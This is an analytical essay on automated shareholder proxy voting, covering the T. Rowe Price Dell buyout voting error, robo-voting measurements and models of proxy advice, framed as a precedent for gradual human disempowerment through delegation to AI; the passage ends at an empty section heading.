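# Automated shareholder voting as a precedent for handing ownership decisions to AI

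## How shareholder votes came to be cast by default

Most shareholders take part in company decisions through proxy voting. An agent votes their shares at the annual meeting in their absence, nearly always through an electronic platform. Since the late 1980s, large investors have passed much of this work to proxy advisors, firms that recommend how to vote and often run the software that casts the vote. For many of these investors, votes are now cast automatically unless somebody steps in. This raises the questions of how automatic voting affects the oversight of companies and whether it offers lessons for handing that oversight to AI.

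### The path of one vote

Suppose a nurse puts part of her pay into an index fund that holds shares in an oil company. Her money gains or loses with the company, so in the economic sense she is the beneficial owner. But the fund owns the shares, so it holds the vote. The fund leaves voting to its asset manager, known in US law as an "investment adviser". *Proxy Voting by Investment Advisers*, a 2003 rule from the Securities and Exchange Commission (the federal regulator of US securities markets), covered even managers whose contracts do not mention voting, on the ground that general authority over a client's money can imply authority over its votes.

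The ballot passes through several intermediaries before it reaches the manager. Investors who own shares through a bank or broker hold them in "street name", and the company's books list a central depository, the Depository Trust Company, as the holder of the vast majority of those shares. The company gives the depository a proxy, and the depository passes it down to banks and brokers in proportion to their holdings. Most brokers outsource the remaining steps to a processing firm, as SEC staff explained in a 2007 briefing. In the United States that firm is usually Broadridge, which sends the ballot to the manager, or to a proxy advisor's platform if the manager uses one.

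Voting instructions return through much the same chain. The SEC tells investors that anyone who holds shares through a bank or broker only instructs that intermediary how to vote, so the fund does not technically cast the vote itself. According to a 2010 SEC fact sheet, the intermediary reflects those instructions in its own proxy, and a tabulator adds up the proxies to determine the result. By then the nurse's fraction of a vote has passed through the fund, manager, proxy advisor, processor, bank, depository and tabulator, and quite possibly only the proxy advisor looked at the question on the ballot.

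### What shareholders vote on

Most ballots are routine. The most common item is the election of directors, usually with one candidate for each seat, followed by approval of the auditor and "say on pay", a vote on what the company pays its top executives. Mergers and contested board elections are less common but can decide who controls the company. Shareholders may also put forward proposals, for instance on climate reporting or on who may call a special meeting. A footnote to the SEC's *Commission Guidance Regarding Proxy Voting Responsibilities of Investment Advisers* (2019) traces say on pay to federal securities law and the yearly election of directors to Delaware corporate law, and lists stock-exchange rules as another source of shareholder votes.

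Merger votes are binding, and under Delaware law a merger normally needs a majority of all outstanding shares, so an unreturned ballot counts against it. Director elections are also binding, although under plurality voting an unopposed candidate wins with a single vote. Say-on-pay votes are advisory, and most shareholder proposals are requests that the board may decline. Boards still care about advisory votes, partly because proxy advisors often recommend voting against the re-election of directors who ignore a majority.

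Shareholder proposals may become less common because the SEC plans to withdraw the federal rule under which companies include them in their proxy materials. Its *Rescission of Rule 14a-8’s Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026) would leave the matter to state law and each company's governing documents.

### Why owners delegate

The obvious reason shareholder votes came to be cast by default is their volume. *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape*, by Braswell, Emmerich and colleagues, relays a press report that JPMorgan's asset-management arm will use an in-house AI platform to analyse data for more than 3,000 annual company meetings. At ten items a meeting, a plausible assumption, that makes 30,000 decisions. If each took a quarter of an hour, they would take 7,500 hours, or about four people working all year, and annual meetings cluster in the spring. JPMorgan could easily pay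 for those people, but a manager with a staff of twenty could not spare them. A law-firm article on Mondaq says proxy advisors became central because diversified managers with lean businesses could not analyse thousands of meetings on their own.

The stake in each result is also tiny. Suppose a fund owns 0.1 percent of a company worth $10 billion, a holding of $10 million, and the better outcome of a vote would raise the company's value by 1 percent. That outcome is worth $100,000 to the fund. If the fund's shares have a one in a thousand chance of deciding the result, the expected gain from voting well is $100. Nearly all of that goes to the fund's investors, and a manager who charges 0.1 percent a year collects ten cents. Rival funds that hold the same shares gain just as much per share without having read anything about the vote. These figures are invented, and a very large manager is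 much more likely to decide the result. But for an ordinary manager, the expected fee would have to be at least a hundred times larger to cover fifteen minutes of an analyst's time.

Managers would leave most ballots blank if they followed that arithmetic alone, and the law is a large part of why they don't. In a 1988 letter to the cosmetics company Avon, the Department of Labor, which supervises private pension plans under a statute called ERISA, took the position that voting a plan's shares is part of managing its assets and carries the same fiduciary duties. In 2003 the SEC wrote more broadly that the duty of care requires asset managers with voting authority to monitor corporate events and vote the proxies. Managers came to read the two statements together as a duty to vote on everything.

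Neither agency had asked for that. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Proxy Voting by ERISA Fiduciaries* (2020) places the Avon letter in the takeover fights of the late 1980s, when votes that had been routine began to decide who ran the company and conflicts of interest became a practical problem. The Department of Labor's *Interpretive Bulletins Relating to the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974* (1994) told plans to weigh the cost of voting foreign shares against the benefit. By 2008 the department held that a fiduciary must refrain from voting when the cost is likely to exceed the benefit, according to the history in its *Technical Release 2026-01* (2026). The SEC's 2003 text likewise allowed a manager to skip a vote that cost more than it was worth. But a footnote added that a manager who had accepted the job of voting could not fulfill it merely by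 refraining, which would make a cautious compliance officer reluctant to skip votes.

The 2003 rule also gave managers a reason to rely on outside advice. A manager might have a conflict of interest because, for example, it ran the pension plan of a company whose shares it was voting. It could show that the conflict hadn't influenced its vote by following a pre-determined policy based on an independent third party's recommendations. Daly (2026), *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting*, is a speech he gave as head of the SEC's investment-management division. In it he conceded that the agency's past actions may have led managers to see proxy advice as a "de facto regulatory safe harbor", and that the agency was slow to react when they extended the practice to ordinary votes. Daly wants managers to rely less on proxy advisors, so he is not a neutral source, though here he is criticizing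 his own agency. The Department of Labor had earlier complained of a "misplaced belief" that fiduciaries must always vote, in a passage quoted by ASPPA, a retirement-industry association.

So managers felt bound to cast votes that were not worth their time to study, and proxy advisors offered to do it cheaply. Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis dominate the business. The Justice Department put their joint share above 90 percent of the proxy advisory market in August 2026, when it withdrew a 1987 letter that had given ISS some assurance under antitrust law. The department was arguing against concentration, but the law-firm article on Mondaq has roughly the same number. That share does not measure how many votes follow the advice, since an investor can buy the research and then vote as it likes.

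### How a policy becomes a vote

The SEC's 2019 list of services that proxy advisors sell includes a platform for handling the mechanics of voting, research, general voting guidelines, and recommendations on particular ballots. A client that sets no rules of its own gets the advisor's standard guidelines, known as its benchmark policy, by default. A client may instead write a custom policy for the advisor to apply, ranging from a few instructions to a detailed rulebook. The proxy advisor Glass Lewis plans to stop offering its benchmark policy in 2027.

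Suppose a policy contains a rule against re-electing any director who missed more than a quarter of the year's board meetings. The proxy advisor's staff find from the oil company's filings that one director attended six of ten meetings. When the ballot arrives, the software applies the rule and marks "against" beside her name. No other rule calls for a vote against, so it marks "for" everywhere else. The manager's staff can change any line of this pre-populated ballot until a cut-off shortly before the meeting. Under auto-submission, the platform sends the ballot on the set date if nobody has changed it. Glass Lewis's records give some evidence of how many clients use auto-submission. Without it, a person has to approve the ballot, but may simply click without reviewing it.

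The SEC acknowledged in 2003 that voting policies are often too general to determine a vote. Where a benchmark policy calls for a "case by case" approach, an analyst at the proxy advisor decides what to recommend, and the client sees that recommendation in the same format as one based on the attendance rule. Braswell and colleagues note that for 2026 ISS moved several kinds of shareholder proposal into this category, including those on climate change and political contributions, which it had generally recommended supporting. If a client used the benchmark policy with auto-submission switched on, its votes on those subjects could have changed that spring without the client doing anything.

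In 2019, the SEC suggested that managers could sample pre-populated votes before submitting them, account for information that companies publish late, and look harder at contested matters. These checks are sensible, but sampling mainly catches mistakes in applying the policy, not a policy that is wrong for the client.

Getting rid of proxy advisors would not settle who votes when the owner does nothing, because votes can be cast by default without them. In the same guidance, the SEC allowed a client and a manager to agree that the manager will vote with the company's management unless the client instructs otherwise or the manager sees a reason to differ. The SEC's 2026 proposal on shareholder proposals would give a company wider discretion to vote the proxies it receives on proposals that were not in its materials, unless the shareholder opts out by checking a box. The agency lists switching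 the default for that box as an alternative.

### The worry about AI, and three effects to test

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces them in each, without any AI system seizing power. Applied to ownership, the argument is roughly that companies serve human interests partly because people own them and can replace their directors. If AI systems come to manage the capital and cast the votes, each owner who delegates may do better that year and still keep legal title. Over time, though, the owners would lose the knowledge and staff they need to intervene, and companies would learn to satisfy the systems that vote. Shareholder voting offers decades of experience with one step in this process, the delegation of oversight, but the comparison is imperfect because for most of that time the software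 applied rules that people had written.

If delegating votes leads many owners to decide alike, the effect should already be visible in shareholder votes. Agreement alone is weak evidence, because nearly everyone votes for an unopposed director with a clean record, with or without advice. Better evidence would be clients of the same proxy advisor voting together on questions where informed investors disagree. The evidence would be stronger still if their votes changed together when the advisor changed its recommendation and nothing about the company had changed. It would count against the effect if clients of one advisor regularly split, or if investors who do their own research reached the same answers.

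Delegation might also move power to whoever writes the default policy. Testing this requires looking at what happens when a policy changes. A proxy advisor would have power if it rewrote a rule, the votes of clients who never asked for the new rule shifted as a result, and boards changed their conduct to comply. But the advisor may be following its clients. Its policy would then be closer to a summary of what investors already wanted, and clients who dislike it can write their own or leave. The ISS revision for 2026 could be read either way. BlackRock, which writes its own guidelines, dropped its expectations on diversity disclosure and some of its climate language for the same season, so the timing alone cannot show whether one followed the other or both were responding to political pressure.

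The last effect is nominal control, in which owners keep the legal right to decide but seldom use it. The Department of Labor wrote in 1994 that a manager who follows someone else's directions on a vote, or delegates the vote, remains responsible for it. But in 2026 it wrote that proxy advisors in some instances keep ultimate control over the voting policies or the casting of votes, though it did not estimate how often. Counting the ballots that owners change can't show whether their control is nominal, because an owner who agrees with the default vote and one who never looks at it leave the same record. An owner who has thought hard about a custom policy has also exercised control, even if they never change a ballot. Owners stepping in when a lot of money is at stake, and getting the vote they want, would be better evidence against nominal control. A ballot that went out contrary to the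 owner's decision, with nobody noticing until the votes were in, would be evidence for it.

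## T. Rowe Price and the Dell buyout: a default that reversed the owner's decision

In September 2013 the asset manager T. Rowe Price voted about 31 million shares in favor of a buyout of the computer maker Dell, although it had publicly opposed the deal and still did. Its voting software had filled in a new ballot with the firm's standard answer, and the ballot went out. The mistake later became an issue in a lawsuit over the buyout price, and the case left an unusually full record. Most of the details come from *In re: Appraisal of Dell Inc.* (Laster, 2016), an opinion by a judge on the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears disputes about company law.

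### How "against" became "for"

In February 2013 Dell's board agreed to sell the company to a group led by its founder, Michael Dell, and the private equity firm Silver Lake. Fortune (2016) reported that T. Rowe opposed the deal when Dell announced it, saying the price was too low.

T. Rowe had its own voting system, which exchanged data with a platform run by the proxy advisor ISS. For each shareholder meeting, ISS's platform generated a "meeting record", in effect an electronic ballot, and T. Rowe's system filled it in according to T. Rowe's standing policies. The policy on mergers was to vote for any that the company's management supported. The system also emailed the portfolio managers whose funds held the stock, who could leave the votes as they were or change them.

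Dell scheduled its meeting for July 18, and the record arrived on July 9. Six portfolio managers decided to vote against the buyout and told the firm's corporate governance specialist. On July 16 the specialist changed the entry in T. Rowe's system, and an analyst made the same change on ISS's platform. A senior manager then emailed ISS, which confirmed that it had received the instruction.

Dell then put off the vote three times, eventually to September 12, while the buyers raised their offer to $13.75 a share plus a special dividend of 13 cents. After each postponement the specialist checked both systems and found "against" still in place, because ISS had changed only the date on the existing record.

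On September 4, though, ISS's platform generated a new record for the September meeting. T. Rowe's system displayed both the old and new records, but on ISS's platform the new one replaced the old one and erased its instructions. T. Rowe's system filled in the new record with "for" and automatically sent that instruction to ISS. Nobody on T. Rowe's proxy team logged in to ISS's platform to check. Laster describes the July email to portfolio managers but does not mention one in September, so the managers may have overlooked a prompt or never received one.

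Laster found that the two systems sent the default vote as part of their routine operation, although Fortune called this a "glitch". The firm's general policy on mergers applied to every new ballot, whereas the six managers' decision existed only as an edit to one ballot and disappeared with it. To vote against the buyout, the staff had to notice each new ballot and enter the decision again, while a vote in favor required no action from anyone.

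### Down the chain and back

ISS sent the instructions on September 9 to Broadridge, which had a power of attorney from State Street, the funds' custodian bank, to vote as clients instructed. State Street got its authority from Cede & Co., the central depository's nominee and the holder of record (the owner listed on Dell's books). So when Broadridge delivered its proxies to Dell's agent, Cede had legally voted T. Rowe's shares for the buyout.

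None of these intermediaries was likely to catch the mistake. Broadridge's proxies gave a total for each bank or broker without listing individual funds, so Dell's agent could not have seen how T. Rowe's shares were voted. ISS had confirmed the opposite instruction in July, but its platform no longer held it.

The mistake did not decide the outcome. Shareholders outside the buyout group cast about 734 million votes for the deal and 400 million against. If T. Rowe had voted its shares against the deal, the count would have been 703 million to 431 million.

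The error took eleven months to surface. US mutual funds must disclose their votes every year on federal form N-PX, and in August 2014 eight of the funds filed forms showing votes for the buyout. ISS had generated the forms from its own data, and T. Rowe's staff had checked them before filing. The forms correctly showed how the funds had voted, and the staff may have been checking only that. The filings prompted inquiries because T. Rowe had opposed the buyout so publicly, and the firm investigated only after those inquiries.

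### Why the vote forfeited a legal claim

T. Rowe's vote also affected its right to appraisal. Under Delaware law, a shareholder who thinks a merger price is too low can ask the Court of Chancery to determine the fair value of the shares and order the company to pay that instead, with interest. The shareholder must demand appraisal before the vote, hold the shares until the merger closes, and not have voted for the merger. T. Rowe had Cede send the demands from July 12 onward, so the firm was preparing to challenge the price in court two months before its software voted the shares for the merger.

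Abstaining or not voting would have preserved the claim, so T. Rowe's clients would have kept their rights if its software had failed and sent nothing. Unlike a lost paper ballot, which casts no vote, a pre-populated ballot becomes a valid vote if nobody corrects it.

T. Rowe's lawyers still had a reasonable argument. The statute defines the shareholder as the holder of record, which was Cede, and Cede votes differently for different clients. In earlier cases the court had looked only at Cede's totals, and allowed appraisal if Cede had not voted for the merger with at least as many shares as were in the claim. Cede had voted nearly 398 million Dell shares against the buyout, far more than T. Rowe needed. But in those earlier cases nobody could show how Cede had voted any particular block of shares. Here the vote could be traced fund by fund through Broadridge's internal control numbers, and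 the funds' own N-PX forms matched. Laster thought it would be absurd to let an investor vote for a merger and then seek appraisal because other investors using the same nominee had opposed it.

The funds also pointed to Dell's proxy statement, which said that shareholders who had already voted against the deal need not do anything further. Laster read this as applying only until a later proxy arrived. Normally the most recent proxy counts because it presumably reflects the owner's latest wishes. In this case the latest proxy reflected a default, and it displaced a decision that six people had made.

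Finally, the funds argued that the instruction was a mistake caused by ISS. Laster accepted that it was a mistake but held that an investor who chooses to use intermediaries bears the risk that they will err or fail to follow the investor's wishes. He drew this rule from older Delaware cases about brokers and nominees, and the reasoning behind it is that the investor could have chosen someone else. He had earlier suggested relaxing the rule for errors at the depository, because federal policy, not investor choice, put the depository in the chain. But T. Rowe had chosen to hire ISS to save itself work.

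The rule makes sense between T. Rowe and Dell, because Dell had no part in the mistake, but it fits the beneficial owners less well. The affected shares included those of a Tyco retirement plan and several John Hancock funds, whose savers had not chosen ISS or written T. Rowe's default. The ruling left those savers with the loss unless T. Rowe compensated them.

### What the error cost

On May 31, 2016, three weeks after ruling against T. Rowe, Laster valued Dell at $17.62 a share, $3.87 more than the deal price. The funds and clients covered by the ruling held 31,052,130 shares, so the difference came to about $120.2 million. A week later, T. Rowe Price (2016) announced that it would pay clients up to about $194 million, covering the difference plus statutory interest.

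The remaining $74 million is too much to be interest on the $120 million alone. According to Laster's October 2016 opinion on legal fees, the statutory rate is five percentage points above the Federal Reserve's discount rate, compounded quarterly. A calculation by the claimants' lawyers, included in the opinion, implies total interest of about 16 percent from the closing of the merger to the end of May 2016. But a successful claimant would have earned interest on the whole value of the shares, including the $13.75 merger price, because claimants don't receive that money while the case is pending. The table shows the interest at 16 percent under different assumptions.

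| Assumption | Lost value | Lost interest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair value $17.62, interest on the $3.87 gap only | $120m | $19m | $139m |
| Fair value $17.62, interest on the full value | $120m | $88m | $208m |
| Fair value equal to the deal price of $13.75 | $0 | $69m | $69m |

The second row is closest to what the clients would have won at trial. Their lawyers' contingency fee of about $22 million would have left them $186 million, so T. Rowe's figure of $194 million is plausible, although its announcement did not include a breakdown.

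T. Rowe ended up paying much less than that. In June 2016 Dell agreed to give the T. Rowe clients the merger price plus $28 million in interest, to settle any appeal. In approving the settlement, the Delaware Court of Chancery (2016) noted that no other claimant could rationally accept those terms, since the others would do better even if they lost on appeal. T. Rowe Price then cut its expected charge to about $166 million, a reduction that matches the $28 million from Dell. Insurance covered $100 million of the charge, according to T. Rowe Price (2017), and T. Rowe Price's *Annual Report 2017* records another $50 million, which leaves roughly $16 million before tax.

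In December 2017 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the valuation, holding that Laster should have given real weight to the deal price and the market price. If fair value was the deal price, the error cost the clients nothing in price. They still lost about $69 million in interest, of which Dell's settlement returned $28 million. The remaining $41 million overstates the harm in one sense, because the interest was partly compensation for waiting nearly three years for money they could have had in October 2013. The $194 million is therefore a fair measure of what the error seemed to cost in June 2016, but not of the final loss. The reversal also removed the support T. Rowe had claimed from the May valuation for its original view of Dell, though whether that view was right has no bearing on whether its vote should have matched its decision.

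### Whose control failed

This is a clear case of a ballot going out against the owner's decision with nobody noticing until the votes were in, so it supports the worry about nominal control. That worry is usually about owners who stop using a right, but T. Rowe had an opinion and specialist staff, and it successfully overrode the default in July. The software then replaced a file and undid the override. The specialist had already checked three times, so telling owners to pay more attention would not obviously have prevented this failure, which makes it more troubling in one respect.

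Better design probably would have prevented the mistaken vote. T. Rowe could have required a named person to approve every merger ballot before it was sent, or had the system raise an alert whenever a new ballot contradicted the firm's last instruction on the same deal. Either safeguard would have been cheap for a firm of its size. The random sampling that the SEC later suggested might easily have missed one record among thousands, but its advice to look harder at contested votes would have covered the Dell vote.

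The case is much weaker evidence that power passes to proxy advisors. The default that caused the trouble was T. Rowe's own, and under their contract ISS based even its recommendations to T. Rowe on T. Rowe's custom policy. ISS's platform contributed to the failure by erasing the July instructions. An ISS employee wrote in November 2014 that T. Rowe was not blaming ISS and that "this was an oversight on their part". That account is self-serving, and the funds later argued the opposite in court. By June 2016, however, T. Rowe itself was calling it an error that "the firm made".

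### How common such errors are

One error doesn't show how often such errors happen. This one came to light because T. Rowe had taken a public position, its funds had to publish their votes, and a large legal claim depended on how they had voted. Those conditions rarely coincide; an accidental vote for an unopposed director would harm nobody, so no lawsuit would open up Broadridge's records. A mistake this conspicuous went unnoticed for eleven months, so smaller ones could go unnoticed forever. That makes their number uncertain but doesn't show that it is large.

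T. Rowe's contract with ISS is a hint of what the industry considered acceptable. It required ISS to vote at 99 percent or more of meetings, and to vote as instructed. For a manager with 3,000 meetings a year, that would allow 30 failures, though this was a target and the actual error rate could have been far lower. The Dell vote would have counted as a success by that standard, because ISS passed on exactly the instruction it received.

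Other documented failures offer only limited comparisons. In the same litigation, five large claimants lost their rights to appraisal of about 1.7 million shares because their custodians had moved the shares into a different name, and another twenty-two lost theirs because the holder of record had not signed their demands. These were paperwork mistakes, and none involved a wrong vote. Laster also cites *Preston v. Allison*, a 1994 case in which a record holder's mistake affected the votes of people who held shares through a plan. The Delaware Supreme Court spared them the consequences because the law required them to hold their shares that way. Errors of this general kind can therefore happen without voting software.

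Estimating how often software reverses an owner's decision would require comparing, across many ordinary votes, what a manager's staff decided with what its funds reported on Form N-PX. Outsiders can't do this because the form records only the votes. The manager could if it kept a record of its decisions somewhere other than on the ballots.

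## Asset managers that vote in step with a proxy advisor

Some asset managers follow a proxy advisor's recommendations on nearly every ballot without separate judgment, a practice critics call robo-voting. T. Rowe Price, by contrast, had its own merger policy and six portfolio managers willing to overrule it. Robo-voting would be the simplest way for many owners to end up making the same decision through delegation. Several researchers have tried to measure it by counting the managers whose votes match the advice. Their totals are large, but some come from groups with a stake in the dispute.

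### The counts and their sponsors

The American Council for Capital Formation's *The Realities of Robo-Voting* (2018) listed 175 investors, with more than $5 trillion in combined assets, that followed ISS over 95 percent of the time. Placenti, a corporate lawyer commissioned by the council to write a companion paper, adds that 82 of them, with over $1.3 trillion, matched ISS 99 percent of the time. The voting data came from Proxy Insight, a data vendor, and went back as far as July 2012. The council left out investors that voted on 100 resolutions or fewer.

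The council lobbies for business-friendly policy and sent its findings to the SEC while the agency was reviewing proxy advisors. *Should We Worry About Robo-Voting?*, by professors Matsusaka and Shu, describes the council as corporate-funded. The political fight over proxy advisors continues, and Georgetown University's *Proxy Advisors* (2026) cites a December 2025 White House order aimed at "politically motivated" advisors.

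The council also claimed that a manager's size made little difference, but its own totals suggest otherwise. The 82 investors at 99 percent agreement averaged about $16 billion in assets, while the other 93 averaged about $40 billion. Proxy Insight, which supplied the council's data, rejected its conclusion and argued that robo-voting wasn't happening. It based this on the executive-pay votes of the 20 largest managers, which were the least likely to need a proxy advisor's advice. In a letter to the SEC answering Proxy Insight, Doyle (2018), the council's general counsel, conceded that larger investors with enough staff were not robo-voting.

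Paul Rose, a law professor, set a stricter threshold in a 2021 report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank. He classed an institution as robo-voting if it voted on at least 100 resolutions and followed at least 99.5 percent of one advisor's recommendations to vote "for". He counted 114 such institutions in 2020, with assets of $5.01 trillion. Of these institutions, 86 percent followed ISS and the rest Glass Lewis. Because the test considered only "for" recommendations, an investor that approved every item on every ballot would pass even if it ignored every ISS recommendation to vote against an item.

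Rose reports that the number of robo-voters fell by about 6 percent from 2019, perhaps because the SEC was writing new rules. This is hard to reconcile with his count of 33 institutions joining the list and 24 leaving it, which would be a rise of nine unless others dropped out of the data. Eight of the 33 joined only because their 2019 records were missing or they had fallen short of his thresholds that year. Without them, 25 started and 24 stopped, so the practice was probably about as common as in 2019.

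Matsusaka and Shu had better data, covering over 65 million votes by 14,582 mutual funds from 2008 to 2021, and reached a less alarming result. In 2021 about a third of fund families were robo-voters, meaning they followed one source's recommendations at least 99 percent of the time: 22 percent followed ISS, 4 percent followed Glass Lewis, and 6 percent followed the company's own management. But these families tended to be small. In recent years they voted only around 2 percent of the shares, and fewer than 2 percent of elections were close enough for them to decide.

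The gap between five trillion dollars and 2 percent of the vote is smaller than it looks. A manager's assets include bonds, which carry no vote, and shares in foreign companies. The council's list also includes public pension funds, which Matsusaka and Shu left out and where they suspect robo-voting is substantial. They also note that a fund may study a few issues and delegate the rest, which would keep it below a 99 percent threshold. Their 2 percent is therefore probably too low, but it is a better guide to voting power than the dollar figure.

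### Votes within three days of the advice

The speed of voting is also evidence. Placenti reports a survey in which four law firms asked 100 companies about their 2016 and 2017 annual meetings. Thirty-five companies reported a total of 93 cases of adverse recommendations, meaning advice to vote against a management proposal or for a shareholder proposal that the board opposed. Within three business days of an adverse ISS recommendation, votes matching the advice averaged 15.3 percent of the total vote in 2016 and 19.3 percent in 2017.

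An analyst can study one contested proposal in three days, but it is much less likely that the holders of a sixth or more of the votes all did so during the spring rush, so software probably cast many of these votes. The speed matters to companies because most had less than three days' notice of the advice, if any. By the time a company had drafted a reply, many shareholders had already voted, and Placenti says changing their minds was practically impossible in most cases.

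The survey can't show how much of the bunching was due to automatic voting. Placenti calls the sample small and non-random, and he gives no figure for favorable recommendations, so it is unclear how many votes would have arrived in those three days anyway. A rough comparison is Glass Lewis, which by Placenti's account makes little use of default voting and often holds votes until close to the meeting. Even so, 11.8 percent of the vote arrived within three days of its adverse advice in 2017. His comparable figure for ISS is 17.7 percent, which he doesn't reconcile with the 19.3 percent. If Glass Lewis's figure shows what happens without much default voting, ISS's defaults would explain only about six percentage points. That estimate is a guess, because the two firms may publish at about the same time, in which case each spike may include votes from the other's clients.

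Ballots filled in under a custom policy can go out as quickly as those filled in under the benchmark policy, so a fast vote does not necessarily follow the benchmark. Glass Lewis's own records are more direct evidence of which policy a vote followed.

### When agreement is copying

In 2017, ISS supported the pay proposal at Berkshire Hathaway, where Warren Buffett and Charles Munger each earned a salary of $100,000, and 99.7 percent of votes were in favor. Shu (2020) uses the case to show that agreement with ISS is weak evidence that shareholders followed its advice, since few shareholders needed that advice to approve such a salary.

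Most ballots are closer to Berkshire's than to Dell's. Suppose 90 of every 100 items are so routine that any sensible investor would vote the same way. A manager that studies the other ten and agrees with ISS on only five still matches ISS on 95 of the 100, exactly the council's threshold. To reach 99.5 percent, it would have to agree on all ten, and if each were a coin toss, the chance would be about one in a thousand. Counts that use 99 percent or more are therefore much harder to dismiss, but they could still include managers who merely share ISS's views. If a manager and ISS both dislike high pay and long-serving directors, they could agree on all ten even if the manager never read ISS's advice.

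A high overall rate of agreement with a proxy advisor can hide frequent disagreement on some kinds of resolution, as Vanguard's record shows. According to Rose, Vanguard voted with ISS on 94 percent of almost 800,000 proposals, one percentage point below the council's threshold. But Chuah, Mitchell and Tomson, in *Another Link in the Chain*, found that it supported only 6 percent of the 120 environmental, social and lobbying resolutions they tracked for it in 2019. ISS had recommended supporting 80 percent of them, so the two must have disagreed on at least 74 percent.

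Chuah and colleagues compared 23 asset managers with ISS on such resolutions and found little evidence of systematic overreliance. Although 57 percent of the managers matched ISS at least 80 percent of the time, ISS supported most of these resolutions, so a manager that favored nearly all of them would have matched it anyway. As a stricter test, they took 20 resolutions asking for a report on a social issue, of which ISS supported 11. Only Investec agreed with ISS on every resolution it voted on, and it voted on just eight of the 20.

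The test was small, and its sponsor also had a position. In its own summary, *Investors found more timid than hired advisors on ESG voting*, the campaign group ShareAction blames managers for ignoring ISS and attributes the talk of overreliance to business lobbyists. The sample consisted of managers popular with British charities, plus other major firms including BlackRock and Vanguard. The findings could be correct even if other investors, such as a county pension fund, follow ISS on every vote.

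Some investors have openly adopted a proxy advisor's guidelines as their policy, which is better evidence that they follow the advisor than any agreement score. Most of the newcomers on Rose's list had changed their voting policies to match an advisor's guidelines. The Chicago manager Segall Bryant & Hamill, for instance, agreed with ISS on 97.2 percent of more than 1,500 resolutions in 2019. In 2020 it updated its policy to say that it follows ISS's general guidelines on most issues, and its agreement rose to 99.7 percent, a change of about 40 votes on 1,500 resolutions. Stone Ridge Asset Management matched ISS 100 percent of the time in both years, but its policy let portfolio managers call for an override, so it is unclear whether they agreed with ISS every time or never reviewed its recommendations.

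Comparing a proxy advisor's clients with other investors would reveal more, but the advisors treat their client lists as trade secrets. Shu told the SEC in 2020 that this made claims about the severity of robo-voting "conjectural at best". He instead inferred which funds were clients from the forms on which mutual funds report their votes. The SEC did not prescribe a layout, and each voting platform describes proposals in its own words, so a fund's form reveals which platform it uses. Shu assumed that a fund voting on ISS's platform also buys ISS's advice, which seems reasonable but could be wrong for some funds.

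When ISS opposed a director in 2017, its customers were 27 percent more likely than other investors to vote against that director, up from 17 percent in 2012. Both groups voted on the same candidates, so differences between candidates can't explain the gap. But funds that already shared ISS's views had a reason to hire it, so Shu also looked at the 32 fund families that switched to ISS's platform and the 46 that left it. On contentious director elections, agreement with ISS rose by 22 percent after a family joined and fell by 20 percent after one left. Some families may have switched because their views had changed, but that would be unlikely to produce such similar changes in both directions. The advice itself probably changes about a fifth of clients' votes on disputed directors.

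Informed investors disagree on the questions in those votes, so the result supports the worry that delegation makes owners decide alike. It also implies that ISS's clients would have voted the same way without its advice on most disputed votes. Far fewer clients follow ISS on every vote. Shu estimates that 12 percent of its customers did so in 2006 and 23 percent in 2017.

### How cheap advice can crowd out research

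Copying a proxy advisor's recommendations may be harmless, or even helpful, if they are better than the manager's own judgment. ISS's defenders argue that professional investors wouldn't pay for the advice otherwise. *Proxy Advisory Firms* (Malenko and Malenko, 2019) shows why that argument can fail even when the advice is unbiased and more accurate than any single shareholder's research.

In one model, shareholders with equal stakes vote on a proposal that will either raise or lower the company's value. Each can pay for private research, buy a proxy advisor's recommendation, do both, or stay uninformed. Even without an advisor, shareholders do too little research, because whoever pays for it shares the benefit with everyone else. When an advisor offers a recommendation that is cheaper or more accurate than private research, each shareholder has good reason to buy it instead.

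When shareholders do their own research, they get different proposals wrong, and many of those errors cancel out in a majority vote. If they follow the same recommendation instead, they all make the same mistakes, which don't cancel out. No shareholder takes this into account when choosing what information to buy, because the harm falls mostly on the others.

To see how large the effect can be, suppose 101 shareholders have one vote each. Any shareholder who does research is right 60 percent of the time, independently of the others, while the advisor is right 70 percent of the time.

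| Voters who copy | Voters who research | Majority right when the advisor is right | Majority right when the advisor is wrong | Majority right overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 101 | – | – | 98% |
| 11 | 90 | over 99% | 78% | 93% |
| 21 | 80 | over 99% | 29% | 79% |
| 41 | 60 | over 99% | under 1% | 70% |

Each person who switches from research to copying is more likely to vote correctly, because the advisor is right 70 percent of the time and a voter's own research only 60 percent, but the group becomes less likely to reach the right decision. Once 41 people copy, they in effect decide the vote as a block, because the 60 who still do their own research can outvote a mistaken advisor only if at least 51 of them are right. For the group to be right 98 percent of the time, as it is when nobody copies, the advisor would have to be right about 91 percent of the time with 11 copiers and 97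 percent with 21.

In this example, the 41 copiers would do less harm even by voting at random than by copying. The majority would then be right 89 percent of the time, because random votes mostly cancel out. If the copiers didn't vote and a coin toss broke any tie, the result would be right 94 percent of the time.

The example leaves out the strategic part of the theory. In the model, shareholders know that a vote matters only when everyone else is evenly split. If most of the others have done research, an even split is a sign that the advisor is wrong, since good advice and good research would have produced a clear majority. With the numbers above, a strategic voter who had only the advisor's recommendation would follow it only if no more than two others were doing so, so it would be irrational for 21 people to copy it. But software that submits a ballot on a set date doesn't account for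 even splits, so the example's fixed number of copiers may be closer to how default voting works.

When shareholders are strategic, the damage happens differently. In a draft of the paper, Malenko and Malenko (2016) model 35 shareholders whose research is right 65 percent of the time. Without an advisor, each does research with a probability of 44.5 percent and otherwise guesses, so the majority is correct about 79 percent of the time. An advisor improves on that only if it is right more than 92 percent of the time. The threshold is so high partly because the advisor has a monopoly and sets its fee to maximize profit. Only about one shareholder in six pays the fee that a very accurate advisor charges. The rest guess, and nobody does research any more. If research cost half as much, more shareholders would do it if there were no advisor, and even a perfect advisor would make correct decisions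 less likely.

Breaking up the market for proxy advice could therefore make voting decisions worse by lowering fees. When the advice is mediocre and some shareholders still do their own research, cheaper advice leads more of them to stop, which lowers the quality of decisions. Lower fees improve decisions only once no shareholders are doing research.

### Where the theory applies

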